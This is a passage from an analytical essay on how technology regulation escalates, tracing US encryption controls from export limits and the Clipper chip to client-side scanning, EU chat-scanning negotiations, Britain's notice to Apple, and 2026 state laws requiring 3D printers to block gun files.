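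Volokh suggests that a constitutional right can stop a slippery slope partway, because voters who trust the courts to block a total ban on guns or abortion can accept a small restriction without fearing that it will lead to one. A compromise that gives both sides something can also stop it, since neither side can then claim momentum. If he is right, countries with strong constitutional rights should pass modest first rules more often and sweeping second ones less often.

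Theorists say least about the possibility that policing has improved, which complicates the view that failure drives escalation. California passed its printer law in 2026 although, by the governor's count, police were already recovering far fewer ghost guns than in 2021. A theory that starts from a worsening problem does not obviously fit this case. Volokh's argument that one step can make the next cheaper may fit better, as may a legislature's wish to finish what it started.

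## Cryptography: from limits on publication and export to scanning on the phone

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials have tried to limit it since the 1970s, but their efforts only partly fit the pattern of escalation. There was no output rule to fail first, because no American law forbade people to send unreadable messages. Officials wanted to protect their power to investigate. With a warrant, police could have a phone company connect them to a suspect's line, but if the suspect encrypted the call, the company could obey the warrant and the police would hear only noise. Officials therefore turned from the phone company to the design of the devices and software that did the encrypting.

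Supporters of these proposals could answer that the relevant output rules are the laws against drug dealing and terrorism, which police cannot enforce without evidence. On that view, the phone company was already a gatekeeper, and officials were moving from one infrastructure control to a broader one. But in the 1990s officials were mostly predicting that encryption would stop police from getting evidence. American judges authorised roughly a thousand criminal wiretaps a year early in that decade. The courts' annual *Wiretap Report* first included figures on encryption for the year 2000, when police encountered it in 22 wiretaps and got the plain text every time.

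### Pressure on researchers

Until the mid-1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, did most of the country's serious work on codes, in secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE, a society for electrical engineers, that speakers at a coming conference might break arms-export law, which covered technical data about encryption. He wrote as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later found that the agency had not prompted him to write. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak, but on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented their papers himself while they stood beside him.

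In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and lifted both after the press covered the story. That year Justice Department lawyers advised that using export law to block research papers would be unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, kept asking for some control. In 1981 a study group recommended, over Davida's dissent, that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could request changes but not require them. It had little choice but to accept this, because the law gave it no stronger power and the central ideas were already in print.

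### Limits on exported keys

Export law still applied to products. The government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the main test was the length of the key. A 40-bit key (40 ones and zeros) has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on quick approval for products with 40-bit keys. The government's own civilian standard, DES, used 56 bits, which allows 65,536 times as many keys. Exporters could rarely get a licence for it outside banking.

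Computers soon became fast enough to break 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days on about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines to find the key to one message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. At that speed, the machine could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

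The limits did not keep strong encryption inside the country either. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Export law also did not cover sales within the United States, so it did not address the FBI's worry about AT&T's plan to sell a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls with DES.

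### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration's answer to the AT&T device came in April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a "voluntary program" to make phone calls more secure "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement". Its centrepiece was the Clipper chip, which used *key escrow*, a design in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that authorities can read messages. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, a technical summary from a computer scientist who supported the plan, described two escrow agencies that each held part of every key. It worked like this:

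1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key of its own. The government split that key into two parts and gave one to each agency.
2. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a fresh key for that call, the session key.
3. Each chip encrypted the session key with its permanent key and sent the result, along with its serial number, at the start of the call.
4. The chip at the other end checked that this extra data was there and looked valid. If not, it refused to decrypt the call.
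5. Police with a warrant read the serial number, got the two parts from the agencies, put them together, recovered the session key and listened.

One part alone was useless to an agency that wanted to cheat. Suppose a permanent key were 1011 and the agencies held 0110 and 1101. Writing a 1 wherever the two parts differ gives 1011, but someone who has only 0110 knows nothing about the key, because the other part could be anything. (Real Clipper keys had 80 bits.)

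Opposition began on the day of the announcement, when EFF (1993) published its first analysis and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, or CPSR (1993), called for a public debate. Critics objected to the government holding the keys and to the NSA's refusal to publish the chip's encryption method. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after the pollster explained it. Despite the criticism, the administration made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) argued that encryption used to protect business secrets "can also be used by terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals".

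Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested the check in step 4. It relied on a checksum of only 16 bits, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass. A user could have a chip try random strings until it accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then send that string instead of the real data. The user would still have strong encryption, but the police would recover nothing. Blaze pointed out that this method was too slow for phone calls but not for stored files or email. The government's standards institute, NIST (1994), replied that the basic design objective had been met and that key escrow was "still the only such technology available today".

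A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw, so it does not prove that escrow cannot work. It mattered because an outsider had quickly found it in a design that the NSA had prepared in secret. The commercial problem was harder to fix. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that Clipper used standard encryption techniques and added only a copy of the session key for the government. Customers got nothing from that addition, and foreign customers had good reason to avoid it. The White House had directed the attorney general to buy encryption devices with money from forfeited assets, and the Justice Department ordered around 9,000 Clipper phones, but hardly anyone else ordered any. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress who wanted looser export rules, that the administration would look for a different approach for computer networks.

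Congress did pass one control that year, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to keep their networks easy to tap but excused them from decrypting calls that customers had encrypted themselves. So lawmakers were willing to regulate a small number of licensed phone companies to support warrants, but not the customer's own equipment.

### Key recovery and the domestic limits of 1997

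Nobody had to buy Clipper, so the administration next proposed making escrow a condition of permission to export, which companies wanted. In 1995 it offered to allow exports of software with 64-bit keys if an approved agent held a spare key. In October 1996 Gore offered export licences for 56-bit products for two years to companies that promised to build in "key recovery", which was much the same as escrow. Most large software firms didn't want to make separate products for Americans and foreigners, so export rules could also affect what Americans bought. The National Research Council (1996), in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, advised against any law barring encryption inside the country and suggested that the government try escrow on its own systems first.

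In 1997 Representative Bob Goodlatte sponsored the SAFE Act, a bill to loosen the export limits. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, used the debate to ask for tighter controls, and in September the House Intelligence Committee rewrote the bill as he wanted. The new version would have required anyone selling encryption in the United States after January 2000 to give police immediate access to the plain text. It was the furthest-reaching American proposal, because it covered every product and every user. Two weeks later the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment by 35 votes to 16 and voted instead to set up a technical centre to help police with encryption. The House never voted on either version.

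Most of the legislators who thought export limits were failing wanted to get rid of them, whereas under Volokh's enforcement-need mechanism, support for the strict rule would have grown as the weak one failed. This was probably because the limits fell on American software companies, which were rich, organised and losing sales. Unlike drug dealers, these companies had a lobby, with allies among civil-liberties groups on the left and opponents of big government on the right.

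The government loosened the export limits next. Hoffman and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers who couldn't get strong encryption from an American firm could get it elsewhere. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the controls on source code violated free speech, an argument that returns with gun files. By then more than half the members of the House had signed on to a new version of Goodlatte's bill. The administration gave way in September 1999, and from January 2000 companies could sell mass-market encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single government review. Some controls stayed, chiefly on sales to embargoed countries.

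### Can a provider keep a spare key safe?

The security researchers' case against escrow begins with *The Risks of Key Recovery* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), whose eleven signatories included Blaze and Diffie. Businesses sometimes want a spare key to their own stored files, in case an employee leaves or dies. But nobody needs a spare key to a phone call, because if the call fails, the caller can ring again. The government wanted access to both files and calls, within two hours at any time of day and without the user knowing. That meant new databases of keys, which would be very valuable to thieves, and new staff whom someone could bribe. It also meant giving up *forward secrecy*, in which devices make a new key for each conversation and then destroy it, so that someone who breaks in later cannot read old messages. An escrow system has to keep those keys recoverable.

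According to the 1997 paper, building a secure system at the necessary scale was beyond what the field knew how to do, though the paper did not claim it was impossible. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by many of the same people, argued that the risk had grown because so much more now depended on encryption. It also raised the question of jurisdiction, since an American company that keeps a way in for the FBI will have trouble justifying a refusal to let China's police use it. As an example of how built-in access can be abused, it cited Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 someone turned on the wiretapping feature in a mobile network's switches and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

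Police reply that companies routinely manage comparable risks. Apple and Google guard the signing keys for their software updates, and a stolen signing key could do as much damage as a stolen escrow key. In his 2014 speech *Going Dark*, FBI director James Comey said he wanted a lawful and public way in, not a secret one. *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018), by two officials at the British signals agency GCHQ, proposed that a provider could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat, much as a phone company connects a listener to a line. This would need no store of spare keys. Critics objected that the app would then have to give users false information about who was in the conversation, and that users could no longer trust it on that point.

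Both sides have a point, and they are partly discussing different designs. The 1997 objections are strong against a universal store of keys and weaker against a provider that acts on one account at a time. But a silent listener still requires the provider to keep a way of deceiving any user and to protect it from everyone else. Police can also hack individual phones. In 2016 the FBI got a court order for Apple to help unlock the iPhone of a man who had killed people in San Bernardino, California, but dropped the case when an outside firm broke into the phone. Hacking one phone costs far more than a wiretap, so it can't replace the warrant in every case, but it doesn't affect other people's phones.

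### Scanning before encryption

Escrow lets police read a suspect's messages with a warrant, while *client-side scanning* looks for forbidden content on everyone's device, with no warrant and usually no suspect. Scanning became attractive to officials as more services adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. A company that used to scan pictures on its own servers can no longer see them there, but software on the phone can check a picture before encrypting it or after decrypting it.

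Apple proposed a version of scanning on the phone in August 2021. The phone would turn each photo bound for iCloud, Apple's online storage, into a short digital fingerprint and compare it with fingerprints of known child-abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple could look at the matching pictures and report the account. Apple paused the plan within weeks, after researchers and civil-liberties groups objected, and abandoned it in December 2022.

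*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) made the technical case against such systems. Because the checking happens on a device an attacker can own and study, offenders can learn how to alter a picture so that it no longer matches, or make innocent pictures that do. The list of fingerprints is secret, so a government could add political images to it without users finding out. The paper's broadest claim was that the method amounts to bulk interception, spread over everyone's phones. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child-abuse images, replied in November 2025 that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy.

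That reply is most convincing for known images, partly because searching for them produces fewer false reports. Suppose phones in Europe checked a billion pictures a day. A tool that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in a million would produce 1,000 false reports a day, which staff could review. A tool that has to judge whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, or whether a conversation is *grooming* (an adult approaching a child online for sexual abuse), will make many more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand, it would produce a million false reports a day.

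### The EU's child-abuse regulation

The European Union's proposal is the closest this history comes to an output rule giving way to an infrastructure control. Sharing child-abuse images is a crime in every member state, but many people still do it. EU privacy law ordinarily stops messaging companies from searching private messages, so since 2021 a temporary exception has let them scan voluntarily. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) reports that the European Commission presented its May 2022 proposal as a response to the rapid growth of such material and the inadequacy of a purely voluntary system. The proposal would have let authorities order services to detect abuse images and grooming, including in encrypted chats. Opponents called it "Chat Control".

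The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages in 2023. In the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, one camp, including Denmark, wanted mandatory scanning, while Poland, Czechia and the Netherlands led the opposition. Seven countries in a row failed to broker a deal while holding the Council's rotating presidency, as the campaign group EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026) recounts. Denmark then gave up on its own plan. On 26 November 2025 the Council agreed on a text without mandatory detection, which made voluntary scanning permanent and required services to assess and reduce their risks. (EDRi's larger worry about that text is age checks for messaging apps.)

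Parliament and the Council had swapped positions on compulsory scanning. Parliament is willing to accept it, but only for particular suspects and with a judge's approval, much like a traditional warrant. The Council opposes compulsory scanning but would let companies scan everybody, arguing that voluntary scanning finds real abuse. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), Spain's representative told colleagues that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, and the Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some providers from searching at scale.

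While they argued, the temporary exception lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament had rejected an extension in March by 311 votes to 228. It came back in July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which lets providers scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews reported in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) attributes its return to a procedural manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The Council now wants to make the exception permanent.

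The permanent rules are still in *trilogue*, the talks in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission merge their versions of a law. By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out, and the July record of the talks shows that Parliament had made this a condition for discussing detection at all. A sixth round in late September ended without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). By mid-November at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament wanted searches for known images only. France's representative described giving up on encrypted content as a concession to Parliament. If so, dropping the failed 2022 demand had become a way to bargain for a broader voluntary scheme.

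Encrypted chats may not stay excluded from scanning. Markus Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on 2 December that a leaked text from Ireland, which now holds the presidency, dropped the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could allow companies to choose client-side scanning. EFF had noticed a similar gap in the Council's 2025 text, which forbade weakening encryption but did not explicitly say that client-side scanning counts as doing so. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers also urged the governments to drop indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December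 2026. If they fail, the temporary regulation stays in force until 2028.

### The British order to Apple

Britain has gone further than the EU, with a secret order to Apple. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can give a firm a *technical capability notice*, which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. By default, Apple keeps the keys to most of what people store in iCloud, so it can answer a warrant. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an option that leaves the keys to most of that data only on the user's devices. If a user turns it on, Apple can't provide readable backups or photos in response to a warrant. This problem prompted the notice to Apple, as it had earlier prompted Clipper.

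Britain sent Apple a first notice in January 2025. According to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, it would have given the government access to iCloud users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users that February rather than build a way in. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that Apple appears to have effectively complied by doing so. Britain dropped the first notice after months of talks with the Trump administration and later issued a second one that covers only British customers, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. The American objections narrowed the order, but British users still did not get Advanced Data Protection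 back.

The government refused to confirm or deny any of this for almost two years. Apple and two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, challenged it at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national-security cases. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, and found no proof that saying so would damage national security. "Anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows", the judges wrote, as quoted in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text of the notice remains secret. New British users still cannot turn the protection on, and Apple has told existing users that they will have to turn it off but has set no deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

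A government spokesperson defended the notice by saying that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the notice only required Apple to keep helping as it had for years. The comparison holds for the warrant, but searching one house leaves other people's homes as secure as before, whereas the notice seems to have removed a security feature from every British customer. How much police gain depends on how many suspects move to other services. GCHQ officials argued in their 2018 essay that criminals would not simply switch once they knew of such access, and Martin notes that the tribunal thought adversaries would learn little from the confirmation. Neither point shows how many suspects now leave readable backups with Apple, and the government has not published a figure.

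The tribunal expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. It can hear two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public. One is whether the power covers interception outside Britain. The other is whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers, a kind of control that Congress declined to enact in 1997.

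## 3D-printed guns: from banning the gun to regulating the printer

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by law student Cody Wilson, posted design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files tens of thousands of times within days. The US State Department told the company to take them down while it decided whether posting them required an export licence, since foreigners could download them too. The department relied on arms-export rules that had once covered encryption software, and Defense Distributed argued, much as cryptographers had, that publishing code is speech.

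As with encryption, the federal government had no rule against the product itself to enforce, because federal law generally lets anyone who may own a gun make one at home. Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015 and lost the early rounds, but in 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let it publish its gun files. Several states then sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. The government later moved most non-military guns to the Commerce Department's export rules, which still require a licence to post printer-ready gun files openly online.

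New Jersey acted on its own against Defense Distributed. According to Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the state's attorney general threatened legal action in July 2018, and the company took its files off the web and mailed them to customers on USB drives for the next few months. That November New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to send printable gun files to anyone in the state who lacks one. Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020 and screens out people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The takedown, the law and the screening did not remove the copies that people already had.

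### California's rules on makers, sellers and files

California first regulated guns and their parts. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), a staff analysis of the later printer bill, describes three earlier laws. AB 1621 of 2022 put unfinished frames and receivers (the core parts that hold a gun together) under the same rules as finished guns, so buyers generally have to go through a licensed dealer. It also banned knowingly possessing or making a gun without a valid serial number, or knowingly helping someone else make one. The law therefore applied to sellers of home-build kits, people who assembled them and anyone who ended up with the gun.

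AB 1621 also restricted computer-controlled milling machines, which cut shapes out of solid metal. Only licensed gun makers and importers could buy, own or use one whose sole or main function was making guns. This is a hardware rule, but it is close to an output rule because few people would buy such a machine for anything else.

AB 1089 of 2023 extended the machine rule to 3D printers whose main purpose is making guns. It also let state and local government lawyers sue anyone who knowingly sent gun-making code to a person in California who was not a licensed manufacturer, a soldier on duty or the police. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, sellers also break the law if they market a printer or mill in a way that knowingly or recklessly helps people make guns illegally. If a seller aims its advertising at would-be gun makers and does not check who the buyer is, a court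 presumes a violation unless the seller can show otherwise.

AB 1263 of 2025 extended liability to anyone who knowingly causes, assists or promotes the unlawful manufacture of guns. It defined unlawful manufacture to include making any gun on a printer or mill without a license, making any gun as a minor, and making more than three guns in a year without a license. By 2026 state law also required firms that sell gun-making machines, accessories and loose barrels to give buyers legal notices and check their age.

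None of the three laws imposed a new duty on a parent who bought a printer to make toys, or on the shop that sold it, provided the shop did not advertise the printer as a way to make guns.

### What the counts of recovered guns can show

American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns and submitted them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The Justice Department report behind these figures did not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers, according to Lieb's (2026) Associated Press report on New York's printer law. The total includes guns that people assembled from kits or milled from metal. Part of the rise probably reflects police sending in a larger share of the guns they found as ghost guns became a familiar problem.

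According to the Public Safety Committee's analysis, California police recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of reported crime guns. Between 2019 and 2021, the total number of crime guns rose by 30%, while the number without serial numbers rose by 592%. Ghost gun recoveries then fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023 and, according to the governor's figures, were still falling in 2025.

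The count peaked in late 2021 or early 2022, before AB 1621 passed, and gun violence was falling across the country after its pandemic surge. The law may have helped to keep the numbers coming down, but it did not start the decline. Whatever the cause, ghost guns as a whole were becoming rarer when legislators turned to printers.

Printed guns may be an exception. The bill's author, Bauer-Kahan, cited a report by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. That rise could have started from a small number, and neither committee's analysis gives the counts. Still, both trends could be real. If the laws on kits made kits hard to get, some home builders would have turned to printing, and printed guns would then be a growing share of a shrinking total. This shift may be the best factual case for a rule on printers, though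 nobody in the debate seems to have shown that it happened.

Bauer-Kahan's example was a case from early 2026, when police in Santa Rosa seized three 3D printers and 167 guns from what she described as a ghost-gun manufacturing operation. She said 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. Those guns must once have had serial numbers, so most of them were probably made in a factory, and a printer that refused gun files would not have stopped them.

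### AB 2047 and how it shrank

Everytown, the group behind AB 2047, told legislators that California's recent laws had "focused on prohibition and deterrence", while this bill offered prevention at the source. It could hardly argue that AB 1263 had failed, because that law had passed only in late 2025. Instead, it mostly predicted that printed guns would be a growing problem and argued that the state should act early. Its argument is closer to the FBI's warnings about encryption in the 1990s than to the process Volokh describes, in which voters lose patience with a law they have watched people ignore.

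The Judiciary Committee's staff noted that making guns without a licence was already illegal in California, and that putting a limiting device on machines that can make many other things is "a new step".

A program called a slicer cuts a digital model into thin layers and converts them into movement instructions, which the 3D printer's built-in software, or firmware, carries out. Under the June version of the bill, a manufacturer could put the check in the firmware, so that the printer blocked forbidden jobs, or make the printer accept instructions from only one slicer, which would do the checking. Regulators would also have to consider other designs, including ones that work with open-source software, if they were equally hard to defeat. The state would set acceptable rates for blocking harmless objects and for missing guns, but could not require the software to catch every gun.

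The bill Governor Newsom signed in September omitted most of that detail. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), compares with the June version as follows.

| | June 2026 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | California's Department of Justice, by 1 September 2028 | The same department, but only if ASTM publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible |
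| Start of the sales ban | 1 December 2029 | One year after the department publishes its rules |
| Proof of compliance | Manufacturers attest to each model, and the state lists them | The state may ask for attestations |
| Penalty for an illegal sale | Up to $25,000 per violation | None named |
| Disabling the blocker to make guns | A misdemeanour | No new crime |
| Exemptions | Police, licensed gun makers, many industrial buyers, film-prop studios, private resale of old machines | Printers used only for film props, plus any the state adds |

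The June version was already weaker than an earlier draft, which would have had the state certify the detection software instead of relying on the manufacturer's assurance.

The sales ban now depends on a standard from ASTM, which had not written one when Morales (2026) reported on the signing in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*. Committee staff had heard in June that it might come in mid-2028. If the department found it in July 2028 and took its full 24 months to write rules, the ban would start in the summer of 2031. If ASTM finished just before the cut-off of 1 July 2029, the ban could start as late as 2032. If ASTM had published nothing by that date, the department would no longer have to check, but the law would not be repealed. A later attorney general might therefore claim the power to revive it, though that would surely end up in court.

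The Act exempts existing machines, which protects owners who keep them. But the final text omits the June exemption for private resale, so someone who sells an old printer after the ban begins could be breaking the law unless regulators add an exception. The Act also protects people who share gun files to develop and test blocking software. Without that protection, AB 1089's rule on files would have exposed them to lawsuits and hindered the rule on printers.

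Kerry Stevenson, who runs a 3D-printing news site, guessed in Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) that legislators knew the bill could not work but did not want to be seen voting against gun control, so they weakened it and left ASTM to kill it. They may instead have been responding to the Public Safety Committee's staff, who had found no existing performance standards for such software, doubted that the Department of Justice had the expertise to write one, and suggested more time. Waiting for ASTM addresses these concerns, but it does not explain why legislators also dropped the penalties, which fits Stevenson's guess better. The weaker bill passed the Senate 30 to 10 and the Assembly 60 to 18 (Stevenson, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, 2026).

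### New York and Washington

New York had already passed the first state printer mandate in its budget law of May 2026. New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) bars anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer without blocking technology. The attorney general can seek an injunction, people harmed by a violation can sue, and firms in the gun industry face a penalty of $5,000 per item. A gunsmith with both a state and a federal licence can buy an unblocked machine after the attorney general confirms the licences.

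New York's ban on selling unblocked printers depends on a study by a working group of experts. The companion provision, Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, gives the state 90 days to convene the group, the group a year to recommend standards, and the state nine months to turn them into rules. The ban takes effect a year after that, so the whole process would last three years, until the middle of 2029, if everyone takes all the time allowed. If the experts find that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not write rules until they conclude that it is. New York's rulemaking can therefore pause and restart, whereas California's department can stop checking.

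New York also defined a 3D printer to include machines that cut an object out of a solid block, while California's definition covers only machines that build objects up in layers. Some people who could no longer print a gun might mill one instead, and New York's broader definition covers that method too. As a result, the rule applies to machine shops as well as hobbyists. The state may also keep a library of gun files, including scans of seized guns, for companies that develop the detection software.

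Opponents won some changes. According to EFF, the original proposal made sharing gun files a felony and required every transfer of a printer to take place in person. The final law reduced the crime to a misdemeanour and dropped the in-person rule, which would have been hard on rural buyers.

Washington State's legislature had a printer mandate and a milder bill before it in the same session. The mandate, HB 2321, would have required blocking features on printers from July 2027, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The features would have had to stop "a user with significant technical skill" from getting round them (Washington State Legislature, *HB 2321*). HB 2321 died in committee in March 2026.

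The legislature instead passed HB 2320, which governs what people do with the machines. It bars private individuals from using printers or mills to make guns and parts that state law already restricts, and from possessing the digital instructions for them, according to NRA-ILA (2026), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, which opposed the bill. According to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, the bill would not notably affect normal printing. Everytown praised it in *Washington governor signs landmark bill* (2026), and it took effect on 1 July.

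Washington is now roughly where California was in 2025. If California's sequence is typical, HB 2321 should return within a few years, along with complaints that people are ignoring HB 2320. Its return alone would be weak evidence that failed rules lead to hardware controls, because its supporters wanted it before HB 2320 had a chance to fail.

### Are gun files speech?

The American constitution's First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, and the fight over gun files depends on whether it covers computer code. Three federal appeals courts considered this around 2000. In the 1999 encryption case, one held that source code, which people can read, was expressive when cryptographers used it to share ideas, but the court later withdrew that opinion. The second held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers communicate in it, as musicians do in scores. The third, in a 2001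 case about software that unlocked DVDs, accepted that code can be speech between programmers but upheld a ban on distributing the software, because the ban was aimed at what the code did.

Defense Distributed argued that all code is speech. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, disagreed. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can protect code, but whoever claims the protection has to show that the particular use "involves the expression or communication of ideas". Purely functional code is not protected. She borrowed a comparison from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't give anyone the right to do it.

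The court held only that Defense Distributed's complaint gave too little detail about what its files were and how people used them. It did not decide that gun files are unprotected. The complaint grouped printer-ready files with plain text about assembly methods and federal gun law, which are surely different things. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, and it declined. Another plaintiff might show that gun designers use such files to exchange ideas, and a court would then have to ask whether New Jersey's reasons justify the ban.

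Defense Distributed has petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case and decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed its brief on 25 November (Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case.

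It is unclear whether weaker First Amendment protection for gun files makes printer rules more or less likely. A state has less need for printer rules if it can lawfully ban the files, and on this reasoning the Third Circuit's ruling should somewhat reduce the pressure to regulate printers. Colorado dropped its provisions on files because of First Amendment worries, EFF reports. New Jersey's ban on the files was more than seven years old when New York became the first state to regulate printers.

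But from 2024 California could sue people over gun files, and it still went on to regulate printers. New York enacted rules on both files and printers in one law. A valid ban does not remove files from the internet. Once courts uphold it, the remaining complaint is that nobody can enforce it, which leads to proposals to regulate printers. The ruling also directly helps to defend a printer mandate. The Judiciary Committee's staff worried that forcing manufacturers to install software might count as compelled speech, but were somewhat reassured because code that blocks printing, like the gun files, is arguably functional.

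On balance, the ruling probably makes printer mandates slightly less likely to be struck down in court and does little to change how much legislators want them. A Supreme Court decision in favour of Defense Distributed could have a larger effect, because it would severely weaken file bans while leaving a rule about making objects mostly intact. States that wanted to regulate printed guns would then have fewer ways to do so.

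### Objections and replies

Whether the software can tell a gun from other objects is disputed. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes might look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Stevenson points out that a part's shape does not reveal its purpose, which is what matters. A replica for a play and a working receiver can have much the same outline. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, called such search "mature" and ready to apply to guns. That may be true of searching a catalogue of engineering parts, where nobody is trying to fool the search, but it does not establish the error rate on altered gun files.

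Opponents also argue that skilled people will get round any block, and the bill's drafters partly conceded this by not requiring perfection. Supporters can reasonably reply that a check an engineer could defeat might still stop a sixteen-year-old who downloads a file and presses print. Several of Everytown's cases involve people too young to buy a gun, including a San Jose teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. How long such a check would work depends on whether engineers share workarounds that a sixteen-year-old can use.

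The privacy objection concerns people who aren't printing guns. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the Public Safety Committee that printers lack the computing power to check designs themselves, so every job would have to go to the manufacturer's servers, including medical devices and equipment for protests. Some companies also have to work offline to protect sensitive designs. The California Police Chiefs Association replied that the bill would not affect lawful ownership and use. The enacted text doesn't require an internet connection, and firmware that checked designs entirely on the printer would meet the definition. If the coalition is right about the hardware, though, cheap printers couldn't run that check.

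Opponents also complain that blocking gives manufacturers a reason to lock customers in. A printer that accepts instructions from only one slicer benefits the company that owns the slicer. Repair groups such as iFixit joined the opposition. The June version required regulators to consider open-source designs, but the enacted version leaves this to consultation.

The coalition also warned that a checking system, once in place, "can be broadened and abused". Researchers made the same argument against scanning photos on phones. California's statute confines the block to guns and devices that convert them into machine guns, so the legislature would have to pass another law to extend it. That gives some protection, but the second law would be much easier to carry out than the first because every printer would already have the software.

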